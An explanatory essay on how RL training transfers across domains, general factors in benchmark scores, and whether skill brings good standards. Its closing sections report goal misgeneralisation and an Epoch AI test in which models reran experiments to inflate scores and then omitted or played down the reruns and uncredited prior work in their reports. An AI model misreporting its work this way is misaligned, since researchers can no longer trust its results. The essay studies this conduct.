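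Qwen's lower ToolUse scores after RL show how a habit learned in one domain can hurt performance in another. One prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, which the model had to request from a piece of software. The base model wrote one correct request and stopped. After RL, the model wrote the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated its requests, so its answer was scored as wrong.

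RL also caused more forgetting here than in Huan and colleagues' experiment, which used the same base model and nearly the same training. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a slight rise. Its score for spotting invented facts fell from 35.8% to 29.1%. In one case, the background text gave the dates of a magazine from the 1840s, but the trained model still accepted the claim that *First for Women* had started earlier. Accuracy on WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. This drop differs from the spread of bad behaviour after training on bad examples, because nobody had trained the model to behave badly.

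SFT still did much more damage than RL. It lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them, and Qwen's accuracy on WildGuardTest fell to 24.5%. The damage to Gemma may have been greater because the solutions came from a Qwen model, whose methods probably suited another Qwen model better. But Qwen scored higher after SFT than after RL on AIME 2024 (63.0% compared with 33.1%) and GPQA (56.1% compared with 47.3%).

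In the most encouraging result for transfer, Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training without increasing the number of training steps, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose to 46.2%. Training on programming seems to have helped with mathematics, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that models use some of the same neurons for both.

### RL as a choice between strategies

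RL might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might change how the model chooses among the ways it already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues developed a mathematical account of the second possibility, in which a model answers a problem by first choosing a strategy, such as searching through every case, and then carrying it out.

For a new problem, every training problem gets a weight according to how similar the model's features make the two. Each strategy then gets a score, which is the total weight of the training problems it can solve. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the highest score and $M$ the set of strategies that work on the new problem. If $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities on that problem, the probability of choosing a strategy that works after RL is

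$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

In words, RL removes every strategy outside $S$ and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose the base model uses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that training favours A and B. These two had a total probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, B rises to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and C falls to zero. Whether this helps depends on what the new task needs:

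| Only strategy that solves the new task | Success before training | Success after RL | Success after SFT on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the model imitates a teacher who always uses A. According to a companion theorem, SFT keeps only the strategies that the teacher's examples support most, even if others solve the training problems equally well. RL rewards any strategy that gets the right answer, so it keeps B. This would explain why SFT usually causes more forgetting, and also why it sometimes does better, since the student learns the right strategy directly when the teacher happens to use it.

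The account can also explain how identical training helps one model and harms another. Suppose there are four strategies. A works only on the training problems, B works on both the training problems and the new task, C works only on the new task, and D works on neither. Two models start with equal success on the new task, 0.4, but with different habits:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Success before | Success after RL |
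|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 |

The second model improves because training stops it from using D so often. The first model rarely used D, so training mainly makes it lose C.

The proof simplifies real training. It assumes, among other things, that the model's features never change and that the training problems have no features in common. It also describes the end result of training with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model. In these experiments, no score fell to zero after RL.

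To test whether RL changes a model's strategies, Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training in mathematics. They had another language model describe the method in each answer and group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as we would expect from their account.

But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's programs used a faster search. This doesn't prove that RL created a new method, because if the base model used a method 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers used it.

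Allowing more attempts narrows the gap between the models before and after training but doesn't close it. On BoxNet, a test of planning how to move coloured boxes, Qwen solved 34% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts before training and 51% afterwards. On one of these problems, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. Reweighting existing strategies could produce such a jump only if Gemma already had one that worked and used it less than about 0.3% of the time. When a strategy is that rare, it's hard to tell, even in principle, whether the model learned it in training or already had it.

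The account's larger weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. Researchers can attribute a higher score to training that favoured the right strategies and a lower score to training that favoured the wrong ones. A stronger test would identify the strategies a task needs, measure how often the base model uses them, and predict the change in score before training.

### Which domains gain from outside?

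Some domains benefit more than others from training in a different domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used RL to train separate copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains. They improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will print without running it) mainly after training on problems of the same kind.

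Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems per domain. Their logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and their puzzles cover 36 other types of task. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
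|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did. It seems unlikely that 5,000 logic puzzles about liars taught the model algebra. Both groups of researchers suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that RL on almost anything helps it use that knowledge. On that view, the model has to learn logic puzzles from scratch because they are rare in pretraining text. This is plausible, but neither group measured how much of each subject the pretraining text contained.

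The science scores suggest that some of the gains come from learning the answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. That looks more like learning to finish an answer and mark it properly than learning science. To guard against this, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained until the scores levelled off. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model that was better at following instructions to begin with, and found the same pattern. So format probably inflates the gains but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

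Transfer also depends on how hard the problems are. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training in other domains improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more readily than on hard ones. They also trained a model on mathematics with most of the easy problems removed. Compared with a model trained on the full mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test.

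This helps explain the results of Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), who describe transfer outside mathematics as negligible. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics alone. The models improved on new mathematics tests ranging from easy to hard, but only marginally on HumanEval and a broad science test. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues.

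Tan and colleagues' results conflict less with the other two studies than they seem to. They tested only whether training on mathematics helps other subjects, and Yang and colleagues found less transfer in that direction too. They didn't train on other subjects, so they couldn't have seen those subjects helping mathematics. They also trained on problems from Cheng, Hao and colleagues' collection with the easy ones removed, the kind of training that lowered the HumanEval score. Training on mathematics did little for zebra puzzles in the earlier study too. On a measure that gives partial credit, two 32-billion-parameter models with RL training focused on mathematics scored about 1% or less on these puzzles, while a model of the same size trained in all six domains scored 45%.

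The order in which a model is trained on different subjects affects its scores, because training on one subject can disturb another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. In the opposite order it scored 77.8% and 25.4%, so training on mathematics second undid much of what the model had learned about science. Training on science, whether before or after logic, lowered the logic score by 5 to 8 points. Mixing the subjects avoided the worst of these losses. Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that training on a mixture of all six of their domains worked about as well as, or better than, training on each domain alone.

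All three studies measured transfer in Qwen models, which seriously limits their findings because Gemma behaved so differently. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which even random rewards improved mathematics, often strongly in Qwen but much less in other models. If random rewards raise a model's mathematics score, training on logic puzzles will raise it too, so neither gain is much evidence of shared reasoning.

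### Shared method or shared subject?

Grouping problems by subject may hide what transfers if it is a method that several subjects share. For example, if ten people all shake hands with each other, each person shakes nine hands. That makes 90, but it counts every handshake twice, so there are 45. This method, called double counting, also works in probability. Another method is to find an invariant, a quantity that never changes. If you keep replacing two of the numbers on a blackboard with their sum, the total stays the same, so the last number equals the original total and you can find it without following the steps.

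*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared method or a shared subject helps transfer more. The researchers had a language model write 2,000 problems with solutions, 500 for each combination of two subjects (probability and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements) and two methods (invariants and double counting). They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models on one combination and tested them on another.

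For example, when the test was probability problems that use invariants, one copy of a model trained on combinatorics problems that use invariants, and another trained on probability problems that use double counting. Each of the four combinations of subject and method served as the test once. One set of problems might be better training material than the rest, but over the four tests every set was used once as the training data that shared the test's method and once as the training data that shared its subject, so any such advantage cancels out of the average.

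Across five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on average after training on the same method than after training on the same subject. Goudarzi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry, using two other methods. One was to count the unwanted cases and subtract them, and the other was the pigeonhole principle, according to which ten pigeons in nine holes must include two that share a hole. The advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method gave higher accuracy in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models, four turns and two experiments.

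Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the right subject with the wrong method lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second, while training on the right method raised it by 9.9 and 4.0. The other four models gained a little from a shared subject and much more from a shared method. Their accuracy had started close to zero, so some of these gains must come from learning how to lay out an answer. But both kinds of training teach that, so it can't easily explain why a shared method helped more.

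Extra training data helped only when the training and test problems used the same method. In a smaller check with one run per model, Goudarzi and colleagues increased the number of training problems from 150 to 450. The average gain from a shared method grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from a shared subject stayed at around 2 points.

The 40 comparisons are not fully independent, because each trained model appears in two of them. The problems are also artificial, and the researchers kept only those that the language model naturally solved by the intended method, which makes the methods easier to separate than they would be in textbook problems. All the problems were mathematical, and Han and colleagues would count all eight combinations as formal reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether a method learned in mathematics carries over to law or medicine. The result does fit the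 reweighting account, in which training helps with a new task if it favours a strategy that the task needs.

The result is also evidence against choosing training problems by how closely they resemble the ones you care about. Goudarzi and colleagues measured how similar the problems were in wording and meaning. In both experiments, problems with the same subject as the test problems were more similar to them than problems with the same method, but helped less. However, the researchers compared only the questions, and the models had also trained on worked solutions. Two solutions by double counting probably look alike whatever is being counted, so the useful resemblance may have been in the solutions.

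## Do models improve at everything together?

Training experiments measure transfer by changing one model and testing it again. Tables of benchmark scores give less direct evidence, but it is easier to get because the tables already cover hundreds of models. If the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at programming and science, that would suggest, but not prove, that a single ability lies behind all three.

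The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, and found that the rankings mostly agree. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a benchmark's subject makes a difference to how it ranks models, but not a very large one.

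### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains it. Researchers now use descendants of Spearman's method on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
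2. Standardise each column, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, $G_i = \sum_j v_j z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$ and the squares of the weights $v_j$ add up to 1.
4. Divide the variance of $G$ by the total variance of all the columns.

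If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the weights are equal and the share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

When every pair of ten benchmarks correlates at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance, compared with 10% when the benchmarks are uncorrelated. A large first component therefore means only that the benchmarks correlate, and does not explain why.

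Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, treats each score as a general part plus a part specific to the benchmark:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability and the loading $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's correlation with it. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this hypothesis with the alternative that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability.

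The data clearly favour some general factor over none. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Only one factor was larger than those in random data of the same shape. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In people, the first component usually explains 40–60%, so by this measure models look more "general" than people do.

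### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component, though comparison with random data gave it only borderline support. The first component explained only about half the variance, possibly because the data included video, computer use and games as well as exams. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at working through long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component may therefore reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities.

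Benchmarks also form clusters after the general factor is removed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed it, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with writing short programs (0.53). MMLU, which tests academic subjects, was in neither pair.

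These clusters look more like a division between hard and easy tests than between subjects, since the two mathematics tests are in different clusters. A division by difficulty could appear even if all the tests drew on the same abilities, because models approach full marks on easy tests while their scores on hard ones are still rising.

Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is much like measuring each score from the model's own average. What remains must add up to about zero for every model, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the five remainders have equal variance and always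 sum to zero, their average correlation $\bar r$ satisfies

$$5 + 5 \times 4 \times \bar r = 0$$

which gives −0.25. An average of −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

A different adjustment avoids this problem. Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date, and all ten correlations were positive, between 0.47 and 0.90. Models that scored higher than expected in one subject tended to do so in the others. The same two pairs of benchmarks had the highest correlations, so the clusters are probably real, but they exist within a general tendency for models to do well or badly across subjects.

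Krakauer's "fall" is less certain. The first component's share dropped from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising. Each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

### Newer and larger models

The general factor describes differences between models, not the parts inside one. Newer cars tend to have better brakes and better stereos than older cars, so the two correlate, even though the stereo plays no part in braking. A shared part can also fail to produce a correlation. Brake lights and stereos both depend on the battery, but if all the batteries are equally good, the battery won't make cars with better brake lights have better stereos.

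Newer language models likewise tend to have more training data and computing power for every subject, so they could improve at everything together even if each subject had its own neurons. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the differences in scores on each of Krakauer's benchmarks. Adjusting for it reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar effect in more recent data, using 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Release date accounted for half the variation in the first of three factors, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu points out that the date trend includes real progress, so the adjustment may also remove some of the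 effect of a shared ability that has improved over time.

Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance. Kearns interprets this factor as mainly a stand-in for size.

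One of Kearns's own results weakens this interpretation. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the limit at 100%, the dominant factor split into three, even though the analysis didn't include size. Adding size barely changed the split, so the rescaling seems to have removed the dominant factor, not the control for size.

Many of the models in such tables are also variants of the same base models. Among 4,272 models in Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, the median correlation between scores in different academic subjects was 0.916. But 98% of the models were community versions of other models, mostly from a small set of base models. A fine-tuned version of a strong base model inherits its strengths in both law and chemistry. Every question also had the same four-option format, so skill with that format would help in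 all the subjects.

A broad factor can also appear among tests of a single kind. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models. The factor remained after a control for reasoning, but that control used only one type of letter puzzle, which can't measure everything a model might need for general reasoning.

### Thomson's sampling theory

Test scores can be positively correlated without a general ability, even among models of the same age and size. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent skills can produce such correlations if each test draws on a lot of the skills.

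Suppose there are only four skills, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. They vary equally from model to model and are unrelated, so being good at *a* says nothing about being good at *b*. A test score is the sum of two skills. If one test uses *a* and *b*, another test might use any of six pairs:

| Skills in the other test | Skills in common | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 1 |
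| *a* and *c*, *a* and *d*, *b* and *c*, or *b* and *d* | 1 | 0.5 |
| *c* and *d* | 0 | 0 |

The average over the six pairs is (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0)/6 = 0.5.

The result is the same for any even number of skills $N$. If each test draws at random on half of them, each score has a variance of $N/2$, taking the variance of one skill as 1. On average the tests share a quarter of the skills, and only shared skills contribute to the covariance, so

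$$\text{expected correlation} = \frac{N/4}{N/2} = 0.5$$

With thousands of skills, nearly every pair of tests will have a correlation close to 0.5. By the earlier formula, the first component of ten such tests explains about 55% of the variance, well within the usual range for people. Yet only about 1 in 1,024 skills is common to all ten tests.

Adding progress over time to Thomson's model brings its figures close to those for AI. Suppose release date accounts for half the variation on every benchmark, and Thomson's skills, which alone give a correlation of 0.5, account for the rest. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the first component of ten benchmarks holds about 78% of the variance. The assumptions are illustrative and include no general mechanism, but the results are close to Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 and the 75% reported by Haznitrama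 and colleagues.

Thomson's theory doesn't rule out a general mechanism either. The small skills could be separate circuits, pieces of knowledge, or methods such as double counting, and some might be useful in many domains. If each benchmark draws on half of the skills, many of them must be useful in more than one domain. But the theory doesn't require any single skill to be useful in every domain.

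To describe the same uncertainty, Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world with a "contingent" one. In the deep world, developers can improve only one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude models' distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on long coding tasks did not also make the models exceptional at mathematics.

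### Expert mathematics, unreliable counting

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. If three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 at counting objects in pictures, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but even the best model usually miscounts.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for failures of this kind in 18 models. Their 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

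Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text and symbols. That share is partly due to how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since they started with ones that at least one of five models had got wrong and kept those where failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. The exam is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how often people will encounter them.

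Perception is a bottleneck in other tests too. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), researchers classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. They attributed 53% to misreading what was in the picture, 41% to missing what it implied, such as objects hidden behind others, and 5% to faulty logic. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models accurate captions for physics and geometry diagrams. The models then solved many of the problems they had failed, but not all, so perception wasn't the only difficulty. The five models tested did not include the leading closed ones.

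Haznitrama and colleagues found the same weakness with puzzles from psychology. In one, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box twice. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on a version with pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added the same information as text. On a pattern-completion test, people scored 81% with pictures and about 44% with strings of symbols, while models generally did better with symbols. So no single scale of difficulty can fit both people and models.

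### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring unevenness relative to people. For each task, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. They limit the result $z_i$ to between −3 and 3, so that one superhuman score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across $N$ tasks:

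$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people on everything has an index of zero. They worked through an example with two tasks, a mathematics contest (AIME) and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| Model | Mathematics, $z$ | Visual puzzles, $z$ | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

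The newer model is more even, mostly because it improved at the puzzles. But the index also depends on the tests' upper limits. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics. Full marks would give a $z$ of 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would still have an index of 0.47. The two human averages aren't equivalent either, because people who enter mathematics contests are much better at mathematics than the general public.

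Another approach replaces the single general factor with several, though researchers disagree on how many. Zhu notes that earlier work found three in one collection of 29 models and eight in another of 60, and that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Kearns's three main factors roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, judgements such as spotting sarcasm, and keeping track of many steps. Performance on each begins to improve at a larger model size than on the one before, so, like Krakauer's clusters, the factors may separate levels of difficulty as much as kinds of ability.

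### What one score predicts about another

How well one benchmark predicts another depends on which models are compared. If a model is $z$ standard deviations above average on one benchmark, and the correlation with another is $r$, the best linear prediction for the other is $rz$ standard deviations above average. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations, compared with 1 for always guessing the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The table applies these formulas to the published correlations, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones.

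| Comparison | Correlation | Typical error | Better model stays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, no adjustment (Epoch AI) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 79% |
| Different categories, no adjustment (Epoch AI) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 74% |
| Competition mathematics and graduate science, adjusted for release date (Krakauer) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 83% |
| School mathematics and graduate science, adjusted for release date (Krakauer) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 66% |
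| Nineteen reasoning tasks, adjusted for size (Kearns) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 66% |

If programming scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.68 with mathematics scores, knowing a model's mathematics score would reduce the typical error in predicting its programming score from 20 points to about 15.

The adjusted rows are a better guide for someone choosing between two current models, which are usually close in age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates produce higher correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Epoch AI's correlations are also based on few models, in some cases only five.

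Using more than one factor improves predictions slightly. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that resemble paid work, using three factors instead of one lowered the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where 1 is the variance of the scores. Three factors did better than one with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The four benchmarks did not form their own factor, so a group of tests can add some information without measuring a separate ability.

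Kearns tried a harder prediction, using weaker models' scores on a task to predict the scores of the strongest fifth of models. With factors from the other 18 tasks, the average squared error was about a third of that from model size alone. The factors reduced this error by 93% on a logical deduction task, but by only 32% on "web of lies", which involves working out who is telling the truth.

A model's average benchmark score barely predicts some of its abilities. Across the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested (ten at most), accuracy on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

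We also can't use a correlation across models to predict what extra training will do to one of them. The same mathematics training improved Qwen's planning and made Gemma's worse, even though mathematics and planning scores may rise together from one generation of models to the next.

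## Does skill in a domain bring good standards of judgement?

Benchmarks measure how well a model does when somebody is marking its answers. In ordinary use, often nobody is. A model that writes excellent code might also have good standards, such as never claiming more than its evidence supports, but its coding score can't settle the matter. Part of the difficulty is that "having a standard" can mean any of these:

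1. Recognising it. The model can tell good work from bad when someone asks.
2. Meeting it when rewarded. The model produces good work when someone checks the work and rewards it.
3. Applying it unprompted. The model keeps to the standard when nothing enforces it.

Recognising a good standard is a skill, so better models will probably be better at it. But a system that recognises a standard may not use it to rank its own options. A reward can make a system with quite different criteria behave as if it had good ones, so its actual criteria show most clearly when nothing enforces the standard. For example, a student might be able to spot invented references in someone else's essay and invent none when a tutor checks, but still invent a few when the tutor doesn't.

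### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The usual formula for rational choice shows why the two might come apart. An agent picks the action

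$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Learning more about the world improves $P$, and more computing power helps the agent search through the actions. Neither changes $U$. A route planner with a perfect map can look for the fastest route, or for the one that passes the most petrol stations owned by a sponsor. A better map helps it with both.

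Bostrom's "almost" allows exceptions. For example, an agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers also think that anyone who fully understood morality would be motivated by it. Bostrom replies that a system could still be extremely good at prediction and planning without that kind of understanding.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. A language model gets its abilities and standards from the same text and rewards, so the two could easily be correlated in practice. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour in many other areas, is one sign that training doesn't set them independently.

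A stronger reply is that competence at anything requires some standards. A route planner that ignored closed roads would give bad routes whatever its goal. A model that contradicted itself couldn't finish a proof, and one that ignored error messages couldn't repair a program. So consistency and respect for evidence should come with skill in any domain.

This seems right, but it covers only the standards a system can't break without doing worse at its task. Fairness isn't usually one of them, and since Han and colleagues group judgements about norms with social rather than formal reasoning, we have no special reason to expect practice at mathematics to make a system fairer. Even respect for evidence may apply only to the system's own beliefs. A system could need accurate beliefs and still give inaccurate reports, just as a salesman has to know a car's faults in order to hide them.

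### When the skill carries over and the goal doesn't

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs from left to right, jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters, to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the network still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

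Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The network's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than what the designers intended. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. When they put the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

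Language models can make a similar mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which DeepMind's model Gopher saw ten example dialogues. In each one, the assistant asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as what 6 is, before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask a question first, whether or not it needed the answer.

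A more recent paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies somewhere unusual in 1% of levels. A network that always runs to the right and misses those coins loses only 0.1 points per level on average, so training does little to correct it. But the network loses all 10 points on each of those levels, so they are easy to find if the trainer looks for the largest shortfall from the best possible score. The researchers proved that training to minimise the worst shortfall rules out goal misgeneralisation in their setting, while training to maximise the average score does not. In their experiments on small grid worlds, existing methods based on the worst shortfall were more robust but still imperfect.

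This remedy needs some training levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Moving a coin is an easy way to create them, but it is much harder to construct all the situations in which a research assistant that aims to be honest would act differently from one that aims to look honest.

### Fishing for a better score

Current models write out some of their reasoning, so researchers can sometimes check whether a model recognised a standard before breaking it. They can't check in this way whether the CoinRun network had learned what the coin was for, because it output only game actions.

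*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

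Neither model's method came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

When they got stuck, both models reran almost identical experiments, which lets luck make a useless method look good. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one and the scores differ only by chance. If a researcher runs the old method once and the new one $n$ times, the best of all $n+1$ runs is equally likely to be any of them, so

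$$P(\text{new method looks better}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With ten reruns, that is 91%.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both models also described their methods at length as if they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

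The models showed a clear gap between recognising a standard and applying it. Their beliefs about the effect of the reruns were accurate, as one would expect if competence requires respect for evidence, but what they told their readers did not meet the same standard. Owen and Bye don't conclude that the models meant to cheat, because they think genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour could also be involved.

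Newer models scored higher, but their reports were misleading too. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human invention during training. It got the best score with a method derived from a partial version of that invention. It had searched the code for the invention's name, but its report didn't credit the invention. Fable 5.1 tried the human method, dropped it after several failed experiments, and then presented a change that had contributed little as its main innovation.

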